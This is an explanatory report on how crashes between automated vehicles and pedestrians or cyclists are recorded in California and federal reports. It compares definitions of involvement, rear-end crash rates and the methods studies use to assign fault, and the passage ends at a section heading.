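# Crashes between automated vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists: what the records show about crosswalks, intersections and signals

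## Who records crashes of automated vehicles, and what must be reported

Automated vehicles are cars, vans and trucks whose on-board systems do the whole driving task within set conditions. Companies have tested them on American public roads for more than a decade, and some now run them as taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. They sometimes collide with pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders. Most of what the public can learn about these collisions comes from reports that companies must file with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for automated vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. No other country appears to publish a comparable crash-by-crash record with the operator's account of each collision. Robotaxis also run in several Chinese cities, but research on automated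 vehicles' crashes with pedestrians and cyclists relies mainly on the American reports.

The contents of these files depend on what companies were required to report. The reporting rules have changed several times, most recently in April 2026, and a new rule can raise or lower the number of recorded crashes even if the actual number stays the same.

### Level 4, with and without a person at the wheel

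Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the federal rule on crash reports now in force, adopts that scale. A Level 2 system is driver assistance. It can both steer and brake, but the human driver must stay engaged at all times. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also drives itself only under set conditions, such as particular streets, speeds, hours and weather, but within them nobody has to stand by to take over. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

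Under the federal order, a prototype's automation level is the one its makers intend for the finished system, whether or not a safety operator is present. A test car with an employee behind the wheel and an empty robotaxi can therefore both be Level 4, but their crash records show different things. In supervised testing, the employee can take control, so collisions the employee prevents don't appear in crash reports, and a collision two seconds after a takeover reflects the driving of both the employee and the system. In driverless operation, nobody in the vehicle can take over, so the crash record comes much closer to showing how the system drives on its own.

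The California DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment. Its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside a testing programme. The April 2026 rules require makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each test stage before applying for deployment, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

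Records from 2018 mostly concern supervised test cars, while a record from 2026 may concern a robotaxi with a passenger in the back. The companies have changed too. In the California DMV's public list of collision reports, Cruise, then a General Motors company, accounts for more than half of the crashes in the second half of 2019 and none after October 2023. As of 9 January 2026, Waymo and Zoox had filed all but ten of the listed reports for 2025. Pooling these years therefore combines different systems, companies and arrangements for human supervision.

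### California's OL 316 report

For most of this history, the California record consisted of a single form, OL 316. The *Reporting Collisions* section of the California Code of Regulations required manufacturers to file it within ten days of a collision that caused property damage, bodily injury or death. The section set no minimum amount of damage, so even a scratched bumper had to be reported. It covered any collision that arose from operating the vehicle on a public road, whether or not the automation was on, so the files include crashes of test cars that a person was driving manually.

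The manufacturer wrote the report without input from the other party, and no police officer had to attend the crash. This explains why the collection includes so many minor collisions that no officer saw, though the reliability of the reports is a separate question.

The rule also covered only vehicles on the two testing permits, so it left out robotaxis carrying passengers under a deployment permit. The California DMV reminded companies of this limit in *AV Incident Reporting Email Address* (2023), which told them to keep using the form for crashes "during testing". As companies moved their fleets from testing to service, the form covered a shrinking share of their operations on Californian streets, so a count of OL 316 reports is a poor guide to how often robotaxis crash.

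The DMV had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues used 970 reports, dating from October 2014 to March 2026. These are nearly all the reports made under the state's old rule, which it changed in April 2026.

### The federal Standing General Order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. Before then, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the agency had few sources of timely information about crashes, and the information it received varied by developer. Amended versions of the order took effect in August 2021, in May 2023 and on 16 June 2025.

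The order applies to the carmakers, automation suppliers and fleet operators that NHTSA names on a service list. It covers both testing and paid service on publicly accessible roads nationwide, so its crash reports are the better source on robotaxis. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

A report is due only if there was a crash and the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A crash is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. In supervised testing, a company therefore cannot leave out a collision because the safety driver took the wheel less than 30 seconds before impact. An automated vehicle can also count as involved without touching anything, if its braking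 or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision.

The deadline depends on how serious the crash was. Under Request 1 of the order, a company must report a crash within five days of receiving notice of it if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user". Request 2 covers less serious crashes of vehicles at Level 3 and above, which companies must report by the fifteenth of the following month. They must report these crashes if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000 or, whatever the damage, if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

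Crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists fall under the order's stricter request. The operator must report any strike within five days, however slight the damage, even if another vehicle hit the person. For example, if a robotaxi stops suddenly and causes another car to hit a cyclist, the robotaxi's operator must report the crash. The order defines vulnerable road users as everyone except the occupants of motor vehicles with more than three wheels, which includes motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs or on tractors. Federal totals for vulnerable road users are therefore larger than totals for pedestrians and cyclists alone.

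Before 16 June 2025, companies had to report more, and faster. The original deadline for reporting serious crashes was one day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). These included any crash involving a vulnerable road user, whether or not a vehicle struck the person. Monthly reports covered automated-vehicle crashes with any amount of property damage. The third amendment kept the order's structure but significantly eased some of the obligations, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

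The amendment removed many minor crashes between cars from the record but kept nearly all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The share of reported crashes that involve a pedestrian or cyclist can therefore rise after June 2025 even if the vehicles drive no worse around them.

The series has a second break at the same date. The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance, and NHTSA found that under earlier versions some companies had labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or vice versa. The agency now sorts its published crashes by the system that was engaged, instead of by the system the vehicle carried, as it did before.

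### The change of April 2026

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, and their collision section no longer mentions OL 316. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a company with a testing permit must instead send the state the full text of its federal crash report by the federal deadlines. This requirement took effect immediately, according to California DMV's *Reporting Requirements* (2026). If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 federal requirements will still apply in California.

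California's new rule lets the state demand more data about collisions but covers fewer small crashes than the old rule. The DMV, which describes the change as an expansion of collision reporting, can now demand video, images and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must preserve the sensor data for three years. Under the old rule, if a delivery van backed into a stationary test car and left a $300 dent, the manufacturer had to send the state an OL 316 within ten days. The federal criteria require no report of that crash, because the damage is below $1,000, two vehicles were involved and the test car struck neither a vehicle nor an object. Crashes of test cars under manual control also no longer have to be reported, unless the automation was engaged in the preceding 30 seconds.

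The rules add two kinds of data that earlier researchers lacked. Since 26 August 2026, testing companies have had to report their automated miles every month, with driverless miles counted separately. They must also report hard braking, which the state defines as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more. Each braking report gives the coordinates and the kind of object that triggered the braking, with vulnerable road users as one category. These reports could become a record of near misses with pedestrians, but they are required only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, and many city streets where people cross on foot have lower limits.

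The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies, and the new rules do not change its separate requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). There was no corresponding federal change. In a 2026 paperwork filing, the Department of Transportation still treated the third amendment, which runs until April 2028, as the current order.

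### What the forms hold

California's form OL 316 and the federal report both mix fixed fields with free text, and Alam and colleagues say this mixture makes the California reports hard to analyse in bulk. On OL 316, the manufacturer entered the time and place and marked whether the other party was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, whether the vehicle was in autonomous or conventional mode, and what each party was doing beforehand, such as turning left or standing still. It then described the collision in its own words. The federal report is similar, with fields for the location, the other party, whether the automation was engaged, the vehicle's movement before the crash and the worst injury alleged, followed by a narrative.

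Neither form has a separate field for crosswalks, signal colour or signal timing. Crosswalks and signal colour enter the record only if the company's writer mentions them. In a federal report from February 2026, reproduced on the *NHTSA SGO crash report* page of the website Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo vehicle in San Francisco had stopped at an intersection for a red light when it and an SUV collided. The red light appears only in the narrative, and the public version masks the street names, so readers cannot look up the intersection. Researchers have to get a signal's timing plan from the city or state agency that runs the signal.

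### Police records

Crashes involving human drivers are usually counted from police reports, which have a different reporting threshold. According to the Shouse Law Group, a California law firm, drivers in the state must notify the police when a crash injures or kills someone. They must also notify the DMV, on form SR-1, when a crash causes an injury, a death or at least $1,000 of damage. Many minor crashes are reported to neither. Automated vehicles, by contrast, record their own collisions, and their operators face federal penalties for failing to report them. Comparing operators' reports with police counts therefore requires an adjustment, because the operators' reports are nearly complete and the police counts omit many crashes.

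Police reports have strengths that the operators' reports lack. The officer who writes one can hear both sides, and California's police form includes a code for whether a pedestrian was crossing inside a crosswalk. In San Francisco, police reports may also be unusually complete for automated vehicles. *Who Is Liable in a California Driverless Vehicle Collision?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a police directive that requires officers to document crashes with these vehicles even when no one is hurt. A harmless collision with a human driver need not be recorded, so the city's police files cover minor crashes more fully for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

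### One small crash, followed through the records

In one common kind of event, an automated test vehicle is stopped at a red light in San Francisco with its system engaged, and a person on a scooter brushes its side while squeezing past. Which records include the event depends on its outcome and date.

| Outcome | OL 316 (until April 2026) | Federal order (since June 2025) | Duty to notify police |
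|---|---|---|---|
| No damage, no injury | No report | No report | None |
| $200 scratch, rider unhurt | Due in 10 days | Due in 5 days if this is a "strike"; otherwise perhaps in the monthly report | None |
| Bruised rider, no hospital, no damage | Due in 10 days | Due in 5 days if this is a "strike"; otherwise no report | Yes |
| Rider goes to hospital | Due in 10 days | Due in 5 days | Yes |

The doubt in the middle rows comes from the wording of the federal order. Its explanatory text refers to a vulnerable road user who "is struck by any vehicle involved in the crash", and here the rider ran into a vehicle that was not moving. If that does not count as being struck, the scratch is reportable only if the test vehicle was the sole vehicle involved, which depends on whether a scooter is a vehicle. The order defines "motor vehicle" but not "vehicle". Given the penalties, a cautious company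 would probably file within five days and let NHTSA decide whether the crash was reportable, but a less cautious one could file nothing for the bruised rider. This question did not arise under the versions in force before June 2025, because the rider was plainly involved.

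## Direct and indirect involvement of pedestrians and cyclists

A scooter rider who brushes the side of a stationary test car is directly involved in the crash. A pedestrian is involved only indirectly if they step off the kerb, an automated vehicle stops, and the car behind runs into it while the pedestrian walks on unhurt. Definitions differ on whether to count this second kind of crash as involving a pedestrian. In the main early study of the Californian reports, including indirect involvement raises the number of crashes with vulnerable road users by more than half.

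### Contact, and collisions that follow from yielding

Kutela, Das and Dadashova distinguished direct from indirect involvement in a study of 252 crashes that companies reported in California from 2017 to 2020. Involvement is direct when the automated vehicle and the pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider touch each other. It is indirect when the automated vehicle collides with another vehicle while yielding to a pedestrian or cyclist. Researchers can tell the two apart only by reading the narratives, because a pedestrian who merely caused a stop is not the "other party" on form OL 316. She appears in the record only if the company mentions her in the narrative.

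The three researchers found 35 crashes involving a vulnerable road user, 14 percent of the set. They count 22 as direct and 13 as indirect in the body of their paper, but 23 and 12 in the abstract. The total is the same, so one crash was probably classified differently. This hardly matters for the direct group, but one crash is about 8 percent of the indirect group, so any percentage describing that group is imprecise.

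Most of the direct contacts involved cyclists or scooter riders. In 10 of the 13 indirect cases, another vehicle struck the automated vehicle while it was yielding to a pedestrian. The difference probably reflects how people move through traffic. Cyclists and scooter riders travel alongside cars and squeeze between them, so a small misjudgement can bring them into contact with a door or mirror. Pedestrians usually cross in front of the vehicle, in view of its sensors. The vehicle stops, and the driver behind is then the person most likely to hit something.

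The indirect crashes also tended to leave minor damage on the rear bumper, and they were more likely than the direct ones to happen with the automation on. This is consistent with the system's stops surprising following drivers, but a dozen crashes are too few to establish it. Palit et al. (2025) object that the whole dataset was too small to train the text classifiers Kutela and colleagues used. That objection applies much less to the simple count of 35.

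### How the rule changes the count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counts a pedestrian or cyclist as involved only if there was contact. The three researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They took the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and read the narratives of the remaining 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened away from public roads, those under manual control, and those too slight to call a crash, such as running over small debris. This left 736. They accepted the coding of a case if at least two of them agreed on it, and all three discussed the other cases.

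The paper counts a crash as involving a pedestrian only if the pedestrian was in contact with something in the crash. For example, it excludes crashes in which a vehicle brakes for a pedestrian and is then hit from behind. It reports 39 crashes with pedestrians, 20 with cyclists and 10 with users of micromobility devices, such as electric scooters. It lists another 14 with motorcyclists separately.

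| Study | Crashes | What counts as involvement | Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or riders of small devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutela and colleagues, wide definition | 252, California, 2017–2020 | Contact, or a collision while yielding | 35 (13.9%) |
| Kutela and colleagues, contact only | The same 252 | Contact | 22 or 23 (about 9%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 736, nationwide, 2021–2024 | Contact | 69 (9.4%) |
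| Alam and colleagues | 970, California, 2014–2026 | The "other party" that a language model extracted | 18 (1.9%) |

When only crashes with direct contact are counted, pedestrians and cyclists account for almost the same share of the older Californian data and the newer national data. The similarity is partly coincidental, because pedestrians make up more than half of the contacts that Teoh and colleagues found, whereas cyclists and scooter riders outnumber pedestrians in the earlier data. Teoh and colleagues also note that, under the broad federal reporting rules of those years, the national data include more very minor events of this kind than police data do.

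Most of the pedestrian crashes were minor. The researchers coded whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 6 of the 39 pedestrian crashes and 15 of all 69 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and micromobility users. Restricting the count by severity therefore reduces it far more than restricting it to crashes with contact.

The choice of definition still matters, particularly for pedestrians. In the older Californian file, 10 of 252 crashes were collisions while yielding to a pedestrian. If they were equally common in the national file, they would make up about 29 of its 736 crashes, and counting them as pedestrian crashes would raise that total from 39 to 68. Nobody has coded the national file this way, so the figure shows only the size of the possible effect. The contact rule counts these crashes among the 262 front-to-rear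 collisions, a category that does not show the pedestrian's role.

Alam and colleagues counted 14 cyclists, 3 pedestrians and a skateboarder in 970 Californian reports. These 18 are fewer than the 22 direct contacts in Kutela's 252 reports, although the larger collection should contain nearly all of the smaller one. A real improvement after 2020 can't explain the difference, because it would lower the share of crashes involving vulnerable road users but not the number companies had already reported by 2020.

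The likeliest cause is the coding. Alam and colleagues gave each report to a language model with a fixed list of questions and allowed one "other party" per crash. When a car hits an automated vehicle that is yielding to a pedestrian, the other party is the car, so the indirect cases drop out by design. The missing direct cases are harder to explain, but the method had several places to lose them:

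- The instructions told the model to treat the other road user as "Vehicle 2 or Other Party", in line with the form. A model that follows this wording could easily label a bicycle or a scooter as a vehicle. The results contain no category for scooter riders at all, though Kutela and colleagues found them prominent among the direct contacts.
- The model had to return "NA" whenever its confidence was below 50 percent. The other party is unknown in 46 reports.
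- A second program sorted the model's answers into groups by fixed rules. When the researchers checked the vehicles' recorded movements for consistency, 686 of the 970 reports failed, and they put 515 of the failures down to contradictions within the report or faults in the sorting program.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not check their results against hand-coded reports. Even if all 46 unknowns were pedestrians or cyclists, the share would reach only 6.6 percent, below the 9 percent in Kutela's direct cases. Either some cyclists were counted among the 901 "vehicles" or the share fell after 2020, and the extracted data can't show which. The figure of 18 is best read as a minimum.

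### Three crashes from the summer of 2026

Both definitions assume a simple event with one automated vehicle, one person and perhaps one car behind. Some recent crashes are less tidy.

In July 2026, a Waymo robotaxi was driving slowly north along a street in Miami Beach, yielding to a pedestrian walking in the parking lane. A car pulled out from the opposite kerb, and the Waymo slowed to a stop. The car then began a U-turn and hit a cyclist. The cyclist and bicycle fell, and the bicycle slid or flew into the front of the stopped Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo gave this account to NHTSA, and it appears in The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots.

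By that account, the bicycle made contact with the Waymo but the cyclist did not, so on a strict reading there was no direct involvement. Most coders would probably treat the bicycle as part of the cyclist, as they would if she had still been riding it, and record a direct contact with a serious injury. A coder could also argue for indirect involvement, because the Waymo had been yielding to a pedestrian and a bicycle is in many respects a vehicle. The definition more or less fits, even though that pedestrian had nothing to do with the collision. Software that searches narratives for phrases like "yielding to a pedestrian" would find one here.

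Under the contact rule of Teoh and colleagues, the Waymo crash involves a cyclist because something in the crash hit one. The rule would code the crash the same way if the Waymo had done the damage. In a well-known 2023 crash, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. In both crashes, another car hit the person before the automated vehicle came into contact with the person or the bicycle. But the Cruise vehicle then dragged the pedestrian and probably injured her further, while the Waymo was standing still, according to its operator.

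The second crash happened early on 26 July 2026 in the Pico-Union district of Los Angeles. According to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into the front left of an oncoming Waymo. Waymo's report lists a serious injury to the pedestrian and alleged injuries to two of its riders, one of whom went to hospital. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that police described the pedestrian's injuries as critical and said four other people were treated at the scene for pain. Waymo told the station that the pedestrian had been pushing a cart across the street. The cause was still under investigation.

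Neither of Kutela's categories covers this crash. The Waymo and the pedestrian never touched, which rules out direct involvement, and nothing in the account indicates that the Waymo yielded to her, which rules out indirect involvement. The crash would probably still count as a pedestrian crash under the IIHS rule, which requires contact with the pedestrian, but not necessarily by the automated vehicle. The IIHS count is therefore slightly broader than Kutela's category of direct involvement.

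A car can also hit the automated vehicle first and pedestrians afterwards. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a crash in San Francisco in November 2023 in which the fleeing car struck a driverless Waymo and another car, then hit pedestrians on the pavement. The earlier impacts may have turned the car towards the people on the corner, or may have made no difference, whereas in Pico-Union the pedestrian was hurt before the car reached the Waymo. A separate category for crashes in which one car hits both a person and an automated vehicle would keep such cases out of the other two groups, and it would be more useful if it recorded which impact came first.

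In the third and simplest crash, in Denver in August 2026, a human driver rear-ended a Waymo that was, according to the company, yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that the driver was cited for following too closely. The crash fits Kutela and colleagues' definition of indirect involvement. Teoh and colleagues would code it as a front-to-rear crash between two vehicles.

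Crashes like the one in Denver are also the most likely to disappear from the federal record. Since the June 2025 amendment, operators no longer have to report a crash just because it involved a pedestrian who wasn't hit, so they can lawfully leave out a light, harmless tap on the bumper of a yielding robotaxi. The same now holds for California's reports on test vehicles. Kutela's 13 indirect cases mostly involved minor bumper damage, so a researcher who repeated the study with 2026 reports would find fewer such cases even if following drivers behaved as before.

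### Whether yielding moves harm to the traffic behind

If automated vehicles stop for pedestrians more readily than human drivers do, they may protect people on foot but endanger people in the cars behind. Early crash reports from California gave this concern some support. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) reviewed 256 reports from October 2014 to March 2020. He counted 122 crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated vehicle from behind while its automation was on or just after it disengaged. These made up 73 percent of all crashes in that mode and occurred at a rate of 17.2 per million company-reported miles (95 percent confidence interval 14.2 to 20.7).

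The comparison data on human drivers had to include minor collisions, so they came from a study of more than 3,500 private cars fitted with cameras and sensors between 2012 and 2014. After the sample was reweighted by age to match the country, its drivers were hit from behind 3.6 times per million miles. In this comparison, automated vehicles were hit from behind at nearly five times that rate.

Much of the gap came from where the vehicles drove. Human drivers in business and industrial districts had a rate of 7.6. Waymo's test cars, which then drove mostly on commercial roads around Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4. The intervals for these two rates overlap. Cruise, which drove in the centre of San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, but there were too few human data from dense city streets to show whether that rate was unusual there.

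Goodall then separated vehicles moving at the moment of impact from those that had stopped. Moving automated vehicles had a rate of 8.4, not significantly different from that of human drivers in urban or business districts. Stopped automated vehicles had a rate of 8.9, compared with 1.8 for human drivers in business districts. If harsh braking were the main problem, the excess should appear among the moving vehicles. He concluded that any effect of automation more likely came from when and where the vehicles stopped, and he left the presence of pedestrians for others to study.

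Kutela's cases allow a rough estimate of how often pedestrians played a part in rear-end crashes. Kutela counts ten collisions while yielding to pedestrians and Goodall counts 122 hits from behind, a ratio of about one in twelve. The two studies cover different years, and some narratives may have left out a pedestrian, so the true share could be much higher. Still, most of the early rear-end crashes probably did not involve pedestrians. Other causes can be quite ordinary, as in two crashes from 2026. In Scottsdale, Arizona, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and its driver was seriously injured, according to the federal report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In Atlanta, a car ran into the back of a Waymo at a red light and a passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury, according to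 another report in The Machine Record. Both crashes happened between two and four in the morning.

Goodall's rates describe supervised test cars from several companies and include the lightest contacts. The figures for driverless operation are much more favourable. In about 50 million driverless miles, Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind and the crash was at least possibly police-reportable. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 22. The rate ratio is 0.60 (confidence interval 0.35 to 1.03), so the best estimate is a 40 percent reduction, but the data are also compatible with no reduction. They give little support to the idea that Waymo's driverless cars are hit from behind more often than cars driven by humans.

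Being hit from behind still accounts for a large share of Waymo's crashes because other kinds of crash have fallen further. In the same data, Waymo vehicles ran into the car ahead only twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Among human drivers, the rates of hitting and being hit in two-vehicle rear-end crashes are equal, since each crash involves one of each. If a driver almost never hits the car in front, other people's mistakes will cause a larger share of that driver's crashes, even if those mistakes are no more frequent than usual.

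The same asymmetry complicates Waymo's larger and more recent comparison with human drivers. Waymo counts 88 front-to-rear injury crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected from its human benchmark. The reduction is 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections and 93 percent for crashes that injure pedestrians. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

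The published total does not separate crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which it was hit from behind, but the proportions in the IIHS study allow a rough estimate. If about 13 in every 15 of the 88 crashes were hits from behind, there were about 76 of them. About half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85, would be hits from behind. On these assumptions, Waymo's cars are hit from behind in injury crashes about 10 percent less often than human drivers are, and nearly all of the 48 percent reduction comes from Waymo's cars seldom hitting the car ahead. The estimate is crude because the IIHS proportions rest on 15 crashes, many of them without injury, but it is a reason not to treat the 48 percent as a measure of how safe it is to drive behind a Waymo.

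Even so, the protection that yielding gives pedestrians and cyclists seems to far outweigh the added risk of being hit from behind. Waymo reports 87 fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 56 fewer with injured cyclists than the benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance. If that benchmark is accurate, 143 crashes were avoided. Even if all 88 front-to-rear injury crashes happened only because a Waymo yielded, which is implausible, they would be fewer than the crashes avoided. Yielding doesn't account for all 143, but no plausible share of the rear-end crashes would reverse the balance. Pedestrians are also likely to be hurt more severely than people in cars, since they have no seat belt, headrest or bodywork to protect them.

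These comparisons leave out one form of displaced harm. When a robotaxi stops for a pedestrian, the driver behind may stop in time but be hit by a third car, or may swerve into the next lane and hit someone there, without anything touching the robotaxi. Such a crash can still be reportable, but Waymo excludes it from the comparison for consistency with police data, which do not list untouched vehicles. The published rates therefore omit the data best suited to testing for displaced harm.

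### The suggestion that vehicles should sometimes not yield

Based on their indirect cases, Kutela and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle should sometimes not yield to a pedestrian when the surrounding traffic is not yielding. If drivers in the next lane and behind keep going, they don't expect the automated vehicle to stop, and one of them may hit it.

California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection, even if other drivers do not. It also requires the driver behind to keep a safe distance to avoid a rear-end crash, and police in Denver applied the same principle when they cited the human driver. A company that programmed its fleet to copy the surrounding traffic would therefore be programming thousands of cars to break the law. However, a vehicle may legally drive on, with care, where the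 pedestrian has no right of way, for instance when someone is standing at the kerb in the middle of a block and has not begun to cross.

The suggestion also strikes an odd balance between damage to vehicles and injury to people in the road. The indirect crashes in Kutela's study mostly left minor damage on a rear bumper. To prevent some of them, the automated vehicle would keep driving towards a person who may already be in the road, when other drivers have shown that they will not stop either.

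A better argument for the suggestion is the pedestrian's own safety. On a road with several lanes, a vehicle that stops can encourage someone to cross and hide her from a driver in the next lane who does not stop. Road engineers call this a multiple-threat crash. It would appear in the records as a pedestrian hit by another car beside a stationary robotaxi, with no contact between the robotaxi and the pedestrian. But the Vehicle Code addresses this danger by forbidding drivers to overtake a vehicle that has stopped at a crosswalk for a pedestrian. An automated vehicle can also reduce the danger while still yielding, by slowing early and stopping well short of the crossing so that drivers in the next lane can see past it.

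Ten crashes are a weak basis for changing how vehicles treat pedestrians. Nobody knows how often the same test cars yielded between 2017 and 2020 without being hit, so the risk of a single stop is unknown. Goodall's finding about stationary vehicles suggests a more modest remedy, which is to make it easier for the driver behind to predict when and where a vehicle will stop.

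## Contact, fault and contribution in reports written by the operator

When a driver ran into the back of a yielding Waymo in Denver, the police decided who had broken the law. In most crashes of automated vehicles, no outside party decides this. Researchers infer who was to blame from the operator's description of the crash. They have used several tests to do this, often calling them all "fault", and the tests can produce opposite results for the same crash.

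### Five separate questions

| Notion | What decides it | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Whether the two parties touched | Kutela and colleagues' "direct" crashes |
| Striking party | Which party moved into the other | The "striking vehicle" of Teoh and colleagues |
| Rule-breaking | Traffic law, as police or a court apply it | The citation in Denver |
| Contribution | Whether a party's behaviour helped to cause the crash | The "primary contributor" of Teoh and colleagues |
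| Avoidability | What a better driver would have done in the vehicle's place | Waymo's simulated human driver |

In the Miami Beach crash, the bicycle hit a stationary Waymo. If Waymo's account in The Machine Record is accurate, a driver making a U-turn caused the crash, the Waymo did not contribute to it, and a better driver in the Waymo's place could have done little to prevent it. A coder who considered only whether there was contact and which party was moving would blame the cyclist.

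Knowing that someone broke a traffic rule does not settle who was at fault or who contributed to the crash. California's Vehicle Code requires a pedestrian outside a crosswalk to yield to nearby vehicles, but drivers still owe that pedestrian due care. The state's courts can also divide responsibility for an injury by percentage, which a dataset with one column for "party at fault" cannot record.

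### Fault inferred from the words "made contact"

In their study of Californian reports, Kutela, Das and Dadashova put the pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider at fault in 21 of 22 direct crashes. Taken at face value, this means automated vehicles almost never cause their collisions with people outside cars.

The three researchers assigned fault to whichever party "made contact" with the other in the operator's narrative. For example, they put a cyclist at fault if the operator wrote that the cyclist made contact with the vehicle's door. This method relied on the operator's account of who moved into whom and did not account for right of way, speed or whether the vehicle had just cut across the rider's path.

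Two recent Waymo reports show that the test can go wrong in either direction. The Miami Beach narrative describes the bicycle as "making contact with the front of the stationary Waymo AV", so the test would put the cyclist at fault. The other report, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, covers a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a child came out from behind an SUV and "the front of the Waymo AV made contact with the pedestrian". The test would put the Waymo at fault, although police said early on that the child had entered the road outside a crosswalk. The test has no built-in bias towards the operator, but its result depends on which party the writer, who works for the operator, made the subject of the verb.

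Three of the cases were deliberate attacks on the vehicle. The attackers were at fault, but these cases don't show how a vehicle drives around people. Without them, the count is 18 of 19.

In nearly every direct crash, the company described a person moving into the vehicle, which is plausible for cyclists and scooter riders squeezing past slow or stopped cars. These descriptions identify which party struck the other, but a later study suggests that they can't be used to determine who contributed to the crash.

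### Striking is not the same as contributing

Teoh and colleagues coded the two notions separately. Of the 159 crashes they considered at least possibly police-reportable, 20 involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes motorcyclists. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in three of the 20. In the others, the road user ran into the automated vehicle or the crash involved several vehicles.

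| Who was involved | Crashes | Automated vehicle struck | Automated vehicle was, or may have been, the primary contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Micromobility user | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Motorcyclist | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| None of these | 139 | 19 | 17 |

The last column reflects worse on the automated vehicles than the one before it. Excluding motorcyclists, the automated vehicle was or may have been the main contributor in 6 of 15 crashes (40 percent), compared with 12 percent of the crashes that involved no vulnerable road user. Fifteen crashes are too few to estimate the share precisely, and the six include "maybe" answers. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the person outside the car is nearly always to blame.

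In at least two of the cyclist crashes, the automated vehicle may have been the main contributor without striking anyone. That can happen when a car turns across a cycle lane and the rider hits its side. The counts for striking and contributing also differ in crashes between vehicles. In 53 front-to-rear crashes, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle three times but a likely or possible main contributor seven times. In 19 angle crashes, it was the striking vehicle six times and a likely or possible main contributor three times.

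Safety drivers probably also made the early Californian record look better. The test cars of 2017 to 2020 normally carried one, and the crashes that safety drivers prevent never appear in the record. The crashes that Kutela and colleagues counted would then be largely ones that other people caused. In the IIHS data, the automated vehicle was or may have been the primary contributor in 4 of 53 crashes with a driver on board and in 19 of 105 without one, but the comparison is rough because the two groups differ in company, city and year.

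The IIHS researchers' judgements also rest on what the companies wrote. Nearly all the federal narratives contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some narratives entirely. Three people read each narrative, which guards against careless reading but can't supply facts the company left out.

### Blame assigned by a language model

Alam and colleagues provide the largest set of blame figures. They used a language model to classify 970 Californian crashes, attributing 804 (82.9 percent) to the other road user, 136 (14.0 percent) to the automated vehicle and 28 to the road or the environment, with two unclear. The model's output covered whether the automated vehicle was responsible overall, the main contributing factor and a level of confidence, so the results do not separate breaking a rule from contributing to the crash.

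The researchers rated the evidence for blame as strong in 943 reports. But the model could not recover the other party's speed in 88 percent of reports or the automated vehicle's speed in 76 percent, and the lane of each party was missing about as often. An investigator would normally want these facts before assigning blame, so "strong" evidence here can mean little more than a clearly worded narrative. Alam and colleagues caution that the shares represent reported attribution and should not be taken as the true causes of the crashes.

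Some reports also concern test cars under manual control, so an employee at the wheel may have been to blame in some of the 136 cases behind the 14 percent. By the model's count, the other party was nearly always a vehicle, so the 82.9 percent almost entirely concerns other drivers and doesn't measure the share of crashes that pedestrians and cyclists cause.

### A typology that starts from the system

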